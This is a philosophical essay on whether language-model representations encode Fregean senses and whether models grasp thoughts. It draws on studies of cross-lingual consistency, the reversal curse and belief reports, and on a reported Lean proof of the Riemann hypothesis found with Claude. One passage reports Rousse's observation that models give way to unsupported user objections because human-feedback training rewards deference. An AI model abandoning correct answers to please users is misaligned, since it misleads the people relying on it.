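Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, argues that the vector space of a language model resembles Frege's realm of senses. Each word's vector is a point in this high-dimensional space. He lists eight properties that Frege gave to sense and thinks the model's representations plausibly have all of them, with only the first open to dispute. The table sets out the comparison, with an assessment in the last column.

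| Property of sense | Counterpart in a model | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| It presents something in a certain way, and anyone who knows the language can grasp it | The model uses the language competently | Weak, since competence with words doesn't show that a vector presents anything |
| Every well-formed name has one | Every name gets a vector | Too easy, since nonsense gets a vector too |
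| A word can have one without having a reference | "Odysseus" gets a vector | Good, but mental images also have this property |
| One thing can have several | "The morning star" and "the evening star" get different vectors | Weak, since "lawyer" and "attorney" do too |
| Many people can share it | Models with similar training form similar spaces, which anyone with access can inspect | Partial |
| A word keeps the same one in the same context | The same word in the same context gets the same vector | Good, but the vector also changes when the sense doesn't |
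| A sentence has one, and may lack a truth value | The model represents sentences whether or not they have a truth value | Partial, since a thought can be true and a vector can't |
| That of a sentence depends on those of its parts | The model builds its representation of a sentence from those of its words | Good, though the sentence also changes the vectors of its words |

Schüle supports the claim about sharing by noting that nothing in a trained model is private, since anyone with access can look at its parameters. But inspecting something isn't the same as sharing it, since a surgeon can examine a patient's brain without thinking the patient's thoughts. Two models that start from different random weights will also usually give the same word different vectors. They may still have the same pattern of distances between words. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) reports that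 this pattern is very similar across models and languages. A word's position in the pattern is therefore a better candidate for something shareable than its vector. Schüle would probably agree, since he calls a single vector "just a bunch of numbers" until one relates it to others.

Another difficulty is that the vector for "Venus" shifts a little whenever the surrounding words change, even if the sense stays the same, so someone has to decide how close two vectors must be to count as the same. *A Type Theory of Sense* (Poernomo, 2026) builds this decision into a formal theory. In its opening example, a model from the GPT-3.5 family continues the sentence "We met them near the bank, just before sunset." Of four continuations, two concern a financial bank and two a river bank. A second model turns each continuation into a vector. The two financial vectors are 0.585 apart, the two river vectors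 are 0.455 apart, and each financial vector is at least 0.652 from each river vector.

Linking continuations that are no more than 0.60 apart gives two groups, which match the two readings of "bank". A limit of 0.40 gives four groups, and 0.70 gives one. Poernomo regards these as results from three different instruments that don't contradict each other. He says his empirical work is at the pilot stage, and "bank" has two references here, whereas Frege's puzzle is about two senses with one reference. Still, the example shows that distances alone don't determine where one sense ends and another begins. Frege's criterion does draw a line, because it depends on what someone could rationally doubt rather than on a number the researcher chooses.

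Schüle's list also leaves out that criterion and the principle that sense determines reference. He holds that the vectors of a text-only model don't refer directly to anything in the world. For Frege, a name like "Odysseus" was an exception in a language whose names mostly refer, and it is hard to see how a whole system of signs could present things in different ways if it presented nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that training can give the vectors reference. Schüle says he has found only something similar to Frege's sense. The two are similar, but any system that gave each expression an internal code that varied with context would have most of the eight properties.

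### Why a vector is not a sense

A follower of Frege would object that a vector cannot be a sense and is at most a vehicle for one, like a brain state or a printed word. For Frege, senses are timeless and nobody makes them. A vector is a physical state of a computer's memory that appears when the model processes some text and disappears soon afterwards. If a thousand copies of a model process the same sentence, there are a thousand such states but only one thought.

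This objection refutes the claim that vectors are senses, but not the more modest claim that they express or encode senses. A printed word expresses its sense because English speakers have a convention for using it. The vectors in the middle of a network have no such convention, so something else has to connect them with senses. Chalmers suggests that a sense mirrors an expression's role in reason and cognition. On that basis, a vector would encode the sense of "the morning star" if it had the right effects on what the model inferred, accepted and doubted. For example, it should help the model infer "It is before sunrise" from "The morning star is visible", which the vector for "the evening star" should not.

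The modest claim has the advantage of allowing two models to encode the same sense with quite different numbers, just as "snow" and "Schnee" express the same sense with different letters. It also gives researchers something to look for, namely what a vector does, since they can't tell from the vector alone which sense it encodes, if any.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) go further and argue that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its role among other concepts. Their main example is "postage stamp". Stamps could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online, so nobody has learned the concept by surveying every possible stamp. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards were introduced, people understood at once that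 they could buy stamps with them, because the concept of a stamp was already connected to that of payment.

This view is called conceptual role theory. It applies well to terms whose reference people can't explain, such as force, mass and acceleration. Most people know little about what these are physically, but they can understand f = ma as relating the three. The theory also explains how a symbol can mean "and", which it does if combining it with the symbols for true and false gives true when both inputs are true and false otherwise.

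Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model could learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the Moon's movements, which gravity produced. They don't deny that reference matters for some words, but treat it as one optional part of a concept's role. In their view, researchers have to look at how a model's states relate to one another to find out what they mean, because they can't determine this from the model's architecture or training objective.

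The theory gives a natural account of how "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, since the two phrases have different connections to sunrise and sunset. But it faces the well-known problem of holism. If a concept's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, any change in those relations changes the meaning. Two astronomers who disagree about whether there is life on Venus would mean slightly different things by "Venus", and so by "planet" and "life" as well, which means they wouldn't be disagreeing about the same thought. Frege rejected the view that thoughts are ideas because it had the same result. A language model also couldn't change its mind about a claim after further training, because the training would have changed what the claim meant.

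One response is that only some connections determine meaning. Perhaps a person must connect "the morning star" with the morning to understand the phrase, but needn't have any view about Venus's clouds. Quine doubted that there was any principled way to separate the connections that determine meaning from those that only reflect what someone believes. Nothing obvious in a network's weights separates them either.

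A defender can instead say that people communicate by having similar concepts, not identical ones. Critics reply that we can't compare two systems of concepts until we have matched some of their concepts. But Søgaard describes how researchers have built bilingual dictionaries from the vector spaces of two languages without starting from any known translations. They did this by finding the mapping that best fits the two patterns of distances together. This shows that two systems can be similar in a way that doesn't presuppose any matches.

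Similarity is still not enough for Frege, because an argument is valid only if its words keep the same sense throughout. If a word's sense is merely very similar in each premise, true premises might lead to a false conclusion. Relations between concepts can also fail to determine a concept's content, as in the network that adds modulo 113, where they allowed 112 readings. A large language model has far more relations to constrain the readings, but Piantadosi and Hill haven't shown that these leave only one.

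### Asking the same question in other words

If a model's answers depend on senses rather than words, they should stay the same when the words change but the sense doesn't. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) tested this in *From Form(s) to Meaning* on a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They asked the model a question in English, had it paraphrase the question or translate it into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, and then asked it the new version. They used the model's own rewordings because it should treat these as equivalent if it treats any wordings as equivalent. They called the rate at which the two answers agreed "multisense consistency".

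A model that answered "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German when asked for the capital of Morocco would be consistent but wrong. Answers can also differ because of random variation, so Ohmer and colleagues measured how often the model gave the same answer when they repeated an English question word for word. For questions about Olympic downhill medallists, it did so 88.9% of the time. When they paraphrased the question in English, agreement fell to 61.5%, and the model often named a different skier.

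The model also had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When Ohmer and colleagues used the German translation of this task, only 51.2% of the model's answers matched its English ones. Most of the disagreement came from the instructions. Translating only the instructions gave 57.9% agreement, while translating only the sentences gave 88.5%. Poor translation doesn't seem to be the main cause, because native speakers judged the translated instructions largely correct, and restricting the analysis to the best translations of the sentences hardly changed the results.

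Ohmer and colleagues take the word "sense" from Frege but admit using it loosely. A good paraphrase may have the same sense as the original, and someone who understood both versions would have no reason to answer them differently. Ava does have a reason to treat Hesperus and Phosphorus as two things, so the model's inconsistency is unlike hers and suggests that its answers depended on the form of the words. The model also tended to answer questions about a country's writers and companies better in that country's language, which suggests that it had learned some facts in one language but couldn't fully use them in another.

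Consistency across languages is harder to interpret when a model is usually right. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent even if it had learned every fact separately in every language. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common store of knowledge, since a model is unlikely to learn the same mistake twice by chance. GPT-3.5 was less consistent when its English answer was wrong, which suggests some of its agreement came from learning the right answer separately in different languages.

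The newer models that researchers have tested still have this weakness. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared 30 models on the same questions in six languages. Larger models were more accurate, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably between languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled repeated answers from Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick, and also found systematic instability. In *SWORD* (2026), models judged 2,500 true or distorted statements in each of eight languages. Some almost never replied that they were unsure, so the gaps between languages came from wrong judgments, not from admitted doubt. Most of these models were well behind the strongest ones available in late 2026, so it is unclear how large the problem is in those.

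### Features that several languages share

A model may give inconsistent answers and still have representations that are independent of language. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had the model complete sentences asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three cases, while other features tracked which language to answer in. When the researchers replaced the activity for opposites with activity for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language. This is good evidence that the model used a shared representation rather than a separate mechanism for each language.

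Training can also make answers more consistent. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Training a model on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in training, but not the most consistent answers. Another method, which rewards the model and pools the rewards across languages, transferred best to open-ended questions and to languages not used in training. This method was associated with less specialisation by language inside the model, which fits the idea that the languages came to share more representations.

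A feature that responds to "small", "petit" and the Chinese equivalent could plausibly encode a sense, because it responds the same way to different words. But these words also apply to the same things, so the feature might represent what they apply to rather than how they present it. To separate sense from reference, researchers would need a feature that responded differently to two names for one object but the same way to each name and its translation.

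### When a model learns a fact in only one direction

Someone who learns that the morning star is the evening star can also say what the evening star is. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models often failed to make this kind of reversal, and called the failure the reversal curse. Models trained on text saying that Daphne Barrington was the director of a certain film could name the film when given her name, but couldn't name her when given the film. The researchers invented the names and films, so the models couldn't have learned the reverse fact elsewhere.

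*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns against the curse's misleading slogan, that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". The problem also affects relations such as marriage, and many sentences with "is" can't be reversed. For example, Venus is a planet, but it isn't true that a planet is Venus.

Researchers have since reduced the reversal curse in several ways. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversal tasks from almost zero to 50% by changing its training data. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid words at various places in training sentences, so that the models sometimes had to work out the name at the beginning from what came after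 it. On the invented celebrities, accuracy rose from near zero to 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B, and a different kind of model, BERT-Large, reached 86.4%. When they never hid the name the model would later have to recall, accuracy fell to 0%.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked at how the models stored the facts. The models' internal states for the two questions were far apart, when they should have been unusually close if a single representation of the fact served both directions. A simple classifier also couldn't tell the step from a fact to its reverse apart from steps to certain other facts (unrelated ones, in Gemma's case). The models seem to have stored a separate entry for each direction. The study used small models and could have missed a more complicated connection between the entries, but it shows that correcting a model's answers needn't produce a unified concept.

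The reversal curse is a poor example of a difference in sense. A rational person who understands "Daphne Barrington is the director" and "The director is Daphne Barrington" can't accept one and doubt the other, at least when both identify the same single person. A model that can use only one of them is sensitive to word order. The failure also mainly affects facts that models learn in training, and models handle facts in the prompt much more flexibly.

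*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) suggests that the curse arises because a model represents a concept differently when it is the subject of a sentence and when the model has to predict it. One remedy it tests relies on each name standing for a separate concept, which the paper admits would hinder learning where there are synonyms. This design would also be poorly suited to learning that Hesperus is Phosphorus, since the model would start with two concepts and need some way to connect them. A system that handles Frege's puzzle has to connect two names to one object without losing the difference between them.

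### Swapping names inside belief reports

Belief reports test sensitivity to sense more directly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem* gives a case like Ava's, in which Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but doesn't know that he is her colleague Clark Kent. A model that is sensitive to sense should accept replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" in "Superman can fly" but be wary of the same change in "Lois believes that Superman can fly."

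*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) looked for this distinction inside GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, both now very old. The researchers paired sentences that differed only in whether they used a name or a description of the same person or thing. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" counted as equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" didn't, because she might know Gagarin only as a neighbour. The researchers trained a probe to tell from the models' internal activity which pairs were equivalent.

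The probe was right 100% of the time, but it could have succeeded just by detecting verbs such as "wants". To prevent this, the researchers joined two clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the name in only one of them. The probe had to classify whether the change was in the clause with "wants". Its accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, where guessing would give 50%.

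This is fairly good evidence that the two models didn't represent the distinction in a form that this probe could detect. It isn't evidence about current models, and there seems to be no comparable test of models from 2025 or 2026. The experiment swapped names for descriptions rather than for other names, partly because pairs of names for the same thing are hard to collect. The researchers added that people without training would probably also call many of the supposedly non-equivalent pairs equivalent.

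One reason people might accept a swap of words in a belief report is that these reports are ambiguous. Kamath and Bradford (2023), in *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?*, give the example "Lilo believes an alien is on the loose". On the de re reading, Lilo has a belief about a particular creature that happens to be an alien, whether or not she thinks of it as one. The speaker can use any words that identify the creature, so swapping them doesn't affect whether the report is true. On the de dicto reading, the words capture how Lilo herself thinks of it. A model that accepts a swap may have read the sentence de re, so a fair test has to make the intended reading clear.

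*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) studied another ability that belief reports require. In some of its stories, two characters each paint an object a colour, and an observer sees only one of them do it. The model must say what colour the observer believes the object is. The researchers altered the internal activity of several open models and concluded that these models keep the colour in a shared "slot" and separate belief from reality by how they route information. So the models had some internal way of tracking who believes what. But no object in the stories has two names, so a model could pass without representing different ways of thinking of one thing.

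### Three reasons for treating two names differently

Suppose a model says that Hesperus has clouds but doesn't know whether Phosphorus does. It may not know that they are the same planet. It may know this but have stored the fact about clouds with the word "Hesperus" and be unable to use it when the question contains "Phosphorus". Or it may have two ways of thinking of the planet, each connected to different evidence. For Frege, the first explanation requires the last, since a rational person can be ignorant of an identity only because the two names have different senses. But a model might fail to connect two names without having any way of thinking of what they stand for.

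A test should use invented names, because models have read a lot about Hesperus and Superman and could repeat what philosophers say about them. Suppose a model reads that sailors call a light they see at dawn Dorna and a light they see at dusk Pell, and that Dorna is covered in ice. If asked whether Pell is icy, the model should answer that it can't tell. The experimenter then tells it that astronomers have found that Dorna and Pell are the same planet, and asks again. If the model now answers that Pell is icy, it had lacked the information that the two are the same. If it agrees that Dorna is Pell but still can't say whether Pell is icy, its knowledge is tied to the name "Dorna".

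The experimenter can test whether the model has two ways of thinking of the planet by asking about a sailor who hasn't heard that Dorna and Pell are the same. If the sailor believes that Dorna is icy, the model should not infer that he also believes Pell is. It should also say that he would look for Dorna at dawn and Pell at dusk. A model that had merged the two names would get these questions about the sailor wrong, although it would still answer correctly whether the planet is icy.

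Changing the words helps rule out the remaining possibility that the model is responding to their form. Researchers could repeat the test in German, or introduce "Dornal" as another spelling of "Dorna" that every sailor knows. The model's answers for "Dornal" should match those for "Dorna" and differ from those for "Pell". Researchers could also look inside the model for features that follow the same pattern, and alter them to see whether the answers about dawn and dusk change while those about ice stay the same. A probe can help when the answers differ between languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), for example, uses probes to check whether a model's internal activity contains the information that a claim is true, even when its answer in that language is wrong. Since a model may handle a fact in its prompt better than one from its training, researchers should introduce the two names both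 in the prompt and through training.

None of the experiments so far combines these checks. Sensitivity to wording and word order best explains the inconsistent answers about skiers and the reversal curse. The shared features in Claude show that some representations do not depend on a particular language, but not that they separate sense from reference. It is therefore reasonable to think that vectors could encode senses, but the evidence does not yet show that they do.

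If a model passed the whole test, it would represent one planet in two ways that affected its reasoning as Frege's criterion requires. Searle could still say that the model only behaved as if it accepted and doubted things. But he would need a reason other than the need to explain how Ava can think of Venus in two ways, because unconscious states would explain the same pattern in the model.

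## What it takes to grasp a thought

Even if a language model's vectors encode senses, on Frege's theory the model thinks only if it grasps thoughts. Frege wrote little about how anyone grasps a thought. *Demythologizing the Third Realm* (Rousse 2015) quotes a manuscript in which he called the process "perhaps the most mysterious of all".

### Seeing things, having ideas and grasping thoughts

In "The Thought", Frege distinguishes seeing things, having ideas and grasping thoughts. Someone looking at the sky may see Venus, have an impression of brightness, and grasp the thought that Venus is a planet. The impression is private. The thought belongs to the third realm and existed before anyone thought it, so the thinker owns only the act of thinking it. Frege adds that grasping a thought must involve a special mental capacity, which he calls the power of thinking.

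All this assumes that people can think about what isn't in their own consciousness. Frege supports this with the example of a doctor treating a patient in pain. The doctor thinks about the pain without having it, and doesn't think that anaesthetising himself would relieve it. He may have an idea of the pain that helps him think about it, as a sketch might, but he isn't trying to get rid of that idea. If people could think only about their own ideas, nobody could think about anyone else's pain.

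An opponent might accept this and still insist that we know about things outside our minds only through the senses, which can't detect thoughts. Frege replies with the example of two people looking at the same tree. Their retinal images differ, so their visual impressions differ noticeably, yet both see the tree in the same place. He infers that visual impressions are necessary for seeing things but not enough. Something else has to contribute, and it can't be another sense impression, because that would be just as private. Without this "non-sensible something", everyone would remain shut in an inner world. And if we already need something non-sensory to see trees, something non-sensory might also let us grasp thoughts.

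The argument shows at most that grasping thoughts is no stranger than seeing trees. It is less effective against someone who thinks the brain locates the tree by comparing the two retinal images. That comparison isn't a sense impression either, but it is an ordinary brain process and doesn't suggest any way of reaching something outside space and time.

### Ideas or language

Frege never says what the non-sensible something is. Michael Dummett took it to be something like a thought, but then people would have to grasp a thought before they could grasp any thoughts. Wolfgang Malzkorn, whose reading Rousse reports and criticises, takes it to be a faculty that turns sense impressions into perceptions. Malzkorn finds a separate explanation of grasping in Frege's remark that something in the thinker's consciousness must aim at the thought, and he identifies that something with an idea. On his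 reading, a person grasps a thought by having an idea of it, and the thought is then in the person's mind only in the weak sense that a pencil is in a hand.

Rousse objects that Frege mentioned retinal images to show that impressions are private, not to raise a problem about how we process them. The comparison with a hand comes from a footnote in which Frege warns that "grasp" is a metaphor, so it is poor evidence for a theory of how minds contain thoughts. More seriously, what Frege calls ideas are images, sensations and moods, which don't seem able to carry a thought. Someone thinking of Pythagoras's theorem might picture a triangle with a square on each side, but the same picture would equally suit the thought that some triangles have squares on their sides.

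On Rousse's reading, people grasp thoughts through their capacity for language. Frege wrote that a sentence enables us to grasp a thought by clothing it in something perceptible. Someone who hears "5 + 7 = 12" perceives only sounds, but understanding those sounds means grasping the thought. The same capacity lets people tell an assertion from an expression of feeling. A walker can contradict a companion who says that the tree is over there, but not one who merely groans. Rousse can also keep part of Malzkorn's view. A person thinking that 5 + 7 = 12 may have a mental image of the written sentence, and that image aims at the thought because the sentence expresses it.

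Rousse's reading fits Frege's remarks about language better than Malzkorn's does, but it has an awkward consequence. If people need a linguistic capacity to see a tree, and not just to have impressions of green, then a dog that runs round the tree doesn't see it. The reading also leaves much about grasping thoughts unexplained, because if understanding a sentence consists in grasping a thought, we still need to explain how people understand sentences.

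Still, the choice between these readings matters for AI. Ideas exist only in someone's consciousness, so if ideas are the means of grasping, an unconscious system can't grasp anything. If language is the means, a language model at least has the right materials, though it may lack the capacity to use them.

### How a timeless thing could matter to a brain

A naturalist will object that thoughts, as Frege describes them, can't affect a brain or a computer. Frege saw this difficulty and compared communicating a thought with handing over a hammer. The hammer leaves the giver's hand and the pressure of the grip slightly rearranges its parts, whereas a person who communicates a thought still has it, and nothing essential about the thought changes. Frege concluded that thoughts have effects only when someone grasps them and takes them to be true. For example, a builder who accepts Pythagoras's theorem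 may use it to decide how long to cut a beam. But if a thought has no effects until someone grasps it, it can't cause anyone to grasp it. The naturalist therefore asks how a brain or a computer could come to grasp one thought rather than another.

In *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm*, Burge (1992) thinks Frege was untroubled because he didn't accept that knowledge requires causal contact. Frege held that perceiving objective things involves having beliefs about them, which in turn involves grasping thoughts. If so, even perception includes a relation that isn't causal. A naturalist who explains belief by causes and functions would deny that perception includes such a relation.

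Burge also finds in Frege an explanation of how reason can know about a realm that doesn't depend on it. On this account, making judgments depends on laws of logic that hold independently of anyone who judges. Judging aims at truth, so everyone ought to judge in accordance with the laws of truth. Nobody even counts as a judge without accepting the simplest of these laws, at least in practice. Frege said that beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours would show a "hitherto unknown type of madness". This explains well why thinkers are entitled to trust basic logic, but it doesn't explain what makes a particular brain state a grasp of the thought that the morning star is Venus, since people can be perfectly rational without ever having that thought.

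The complaint would not apply if the third realm were only a figure of speech. Thomas Ricketts and Wolfgang Carl hold that Frege was redescribing the way people use language, and Rousse agrees. On this view, thoughts are objective just in the sense that people can agree or disagree about them, as they can about a theorem but not about a headache. Burge replies that Frege repeatedly called thoughts independent of our thinking and never qualified the claim. Frege also compared grasping a thought to grasping a pencil, which exists regardless of what happens in the hand that holds it. Burge's interpretation of Frege is better supported. Kamangar (2021) calls this kind of reading, known as Platonist, the dominant one.

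A Platonist can still answer the naturalist without saying that thoughts act on brains. A suitcase with a mass of 20 kilograms is related to the number 20, though the number has no effect on the suitcase. A physical fact about the suitcase makes 20 the right number for its mass in kilograms. In the same way, facts about a brain or a computer might make it right to say that it grasps a certain thought. The naturalist can then ask which facts these are, and philosophers have given three main answers.

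### Ability, experience and commitment

Dummett, Gareth Evans and Christopher Peacocke explain grasping a thought by what a thinker can do. Dummett held that people who understand a sentence must be able to show that understanding in how they use the sentence, for instance by recognising what would establish that it is true. Evans held that thinkers must be able to recombine their concepts, so someone who can think that Venus is hot and that Mars is red must also be able to think that Venus is red and that Mars is hot. Peacocke defined some concepts by the inferences a thinker must find compelling without needing a further reason. To have the concept of "and" is, roughly, to find it compelling to infer "A and B" from A and B, and to infer each of them from "A and B".

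Others explain grasping in terms of experience. Galen Strawson holds that hearing a sentence with understanding involves an experience beyond hearing the sounds. Bourget argues that grasping a thought, as opposed to merely believing it, depends on consciousness. For example, he holds that a person who sees no colours at all may believe on good authority that ripe tomatoes are red, but doesn't grasp that they are.

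A third account appeals to norms, the standards by which a judgment can be right or wrong. In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse (2026) develops Frege's contrast between asserting something and venting a feeling. Someone who sees a food truck's window close may judge that the truck is closed. This judgment commits her to a claim about the world, which she ought to withdraw if the window reopens. According to Rousse, people who can answer for their beliefs can follow the norms of a practice, commit themselves to claims, keep those commitments over time, notice conflicts between them, correct mistakes and explain themselves to others.

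### Copying without understanding

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines a person who consciously and deliberately copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. Krzanowski concludes that consciousness and purposeful action together are not enough for understanding. A language model that turned out to be conscious might therefore still not understand its own sentences.

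The conclusion is correct, but it doesn't refute the experience account, because Strawson and Bourget don't claim that any experience is enough. The copyist experiences shapes and the movement of a pen, but not what it is like to understand the inscription. For a harder test, suppose a drug gives the copyist a powerful feeling that the inscription makes sense, although he can't say what it is about. Most people would say that he still doesn't understand it. A supporter of the experience account can reply that an Egyptologist has a different experience, one with the content of the inscription. This reply is consistent, but it means that a feeling of understanding doesn't guarantee understanding, and that the copyist's answers to questions would be better evidence.

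The other two accounts explain the case more easily. The copyist can reproduce the signs but can't translate them or draw conclusions from them. He is also answerable only for the accuracy of his copy, not for the truth of the inscription. Suppose the inscription says that a king had three sons. If the copyist leaves out a stroke, he has made a mistake. If the king had only two sons, whoever composed the inscription made the mistake.

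Krzanowski argues that current language models also lack understanding, because training optimises statistical predictions and doesn't commit a model to the truth of anything. He points out that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would still be fluent, but this shows little about models trained on ordinary text. A child who grew up among people speaking fluent nonsense would presumably learn to speak it too, but that doesn't cast doubt on whether other children understand English. The copyist also differs importantly from a language model, which can answer questions about a text in words that don't appear in it. Krzanowski allows that norms might in principle emerge from a sufficiently complex system, so his conclusion about current models depends on how they work and not on the hieroglyph example.

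### An argument for understanding without consciousness

Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness*, defend the opposite view of language models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a structure of relations among concepts, which is distinct from anyone's experience of it.
2. This structure can exist and develop without anyone being conscious of it.
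3. A system understands if it responds to the structure in ways that suit new contexts.
4. Language models do this, for instance when they translate an unpublished poem.
5. So language models understand, whether or not they are conscious.

They support the second premise with the mathematical notion of a group, which emerged from the work of Évariste Galois. Once the definition existed, it had consequences that nobody had yet thought of. Frege would agree that these consequences don't depend on anyone's consciousness, though he would add that they held before Galois too. But the example concerns meaning rather than understanding, and an unread textbook on group theory contains meaning without understanding it.

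The argument therefore depends mainly on its third premise, which is a version of the ability account. Those who think that understanding requires experience will reject it. Masi (2024), for example, argues in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* that a system plausibly must be conscious to have meaning in its own right. He discusses a drawing that people can see either as a vase or as two faces. The ink doesn't settle which it is, so he says that a mind must supply the meaning. But the drawing shows only that something besides the ink is needed. An ability theorist could say that the meaning comes from how the viewer goes on to describe and use the picture.

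The disagreement is clearest in the case of colour. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi say that when she first sees red, she gains a new way of accessing something she already understood. Bourget's example of the person who sees no colours suggests that until then she hadn't fully grasped what it is for a tomato to be red. An ability theorist can point out that she couldn't recognise red by sight. But if she had carried a meter that buzzed whenever she faced something red, she could have sorted tomatoes perfectly, and it would still be tempting to say that she was missing something. The experience account is most plausible here. It is less plausible for "5 + 7 = 12", because it's hard to say what experience a person who could count and calculate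 would be missing.

Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi also argue against saying that language models merely simulate understanding, on the grounds that there is no independent test of genuine understanding that the models fail. However, the norm account provides such a test.

### Whether grasping requires commitment

According to Rousse, current language models fail the test because they don't stand behind what they say. They often give way when a user objects, even if the first answer was right and the objection is unsupported. Training on human feedback encourages this by rewarding deference. A correction made in one conversation usually has no effect on the next. Rousse thinks that when a model replies that it was mistaken, it is producing a suitable response rather than withdrawing a claim because the facts have shown it to be false.

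These are reasonable grounds for doubting that a model can be responsible for its claims, but weaker grounds for denying that it grasps thoughts. A timid person who gives in to every objection may understand what the argument is about. Someone with severe amnesia, who will forget a conversation within ten minutes, can still understand the sentence "It is raining". Frege held that a person who asks a question grasps a thought without judging it to be true. Commitment therefore seems necessary for judging but not for grasping. Rousse presents the capacities as conditions for being answerable, which is more defensible than treating them as conditions for grasping thoughts.

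A supporter of the norm account could make the weaker claim that someone grasps a thought only if they know, at least roughly, what asserting it would commit them to. This is close to the ability account, but it has an advantage in explaining mistakes. If a child says that 68 + 57 is 115, an ability theorist has to explain why the child has added badly instead of performing some other operation well, which is the problem Kripke raised with quus. A norm theorist can say that the child was trying to add and got it wrong, but then has to explain what makes addition the standard that applies to the child. A naturalist will want that explanation to mention only natural facts.

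None of this obviously requires consciousness. According to Rousse, Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton have speculated that a system could be competent with norms without having any experience. Rousse thinks such a system might act dependably but couldn't care about being wrong. The experience and norm accounts can also differ on whether understanding requires caring.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

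Mathematics offers a cleaner test than conversation, because there is an agreed standard of correctness and sensory experience matters less. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. When the real part of a complex number s is greater than 1, the function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function, ζ, to all complex numbers except 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of the numbers −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed.

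On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", November 2026). "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer ("Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

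Frege designed his logical notation so that every step of a proof would follow by an explicit rule, with no gaps where an unnoticed assumption could enter. Burge explains that Frege wanted proof to place a proposition beyond doubt, and also to show what ultimately justifies it by tracing it back to self-evident truths. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, finds gaps far more reliably than a human reader. Lean's website describes a project in which AI contributors write and review proofs under human direction while the kernel checks them. Mathematicians have come to rely on such checks. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster held back a result about the equations of fluid flow because Lean had not finished verifying it (Computational Complexity, 2026).

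A gapless proof establishes its conclusion only if its axioms are true. Frege's own system included an axiom from which Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction. The kernel also doesn't check whether a formal sentence expresses the thought that mathematicians care about. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that had already written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Writing one takes care because Lean's library gives the value 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge. If someone had used the sum above to define ζ(s) for every s, the formal ζ(0) would be 0, and the formal "hypothesis" would be false for a trivial reason. The kernel would accept a disproof of it like any other valid proof. People had to grasp the hypothesis to see that a formal sentence expressed it.

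Mathematicians had grasped the hypothesis since 1859 without knowing whether it was true. Frege's distinction between grasping a thought and judging it to be true allows for this. So someone who asks whether Claude grasped the theorem may be asking either whether it grasped the hypothesis or whether it also grasped why the hypothesis is true.

On the ability account, Claude grasped the hypothesis if it could say what follows from it, recognise a false version and use it in new arguments. Finding the proof is strong evidence of such abilities, since nobody could find 17 million correct lines at random. The evidence that Claude grasped the proof as a whole is a little weaker, because a system might be good at finding the next step without being able to explain the plan. The kernel follows the rules for "and" perfectly, but it can only accept or reject what it receives, so it can't explain the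 hypothesis or apply it to a new problem. A mathematician who knows what the zeta function is grasps the hypothesis, but doesn't grasp why it is true if they have seen only the certificate.

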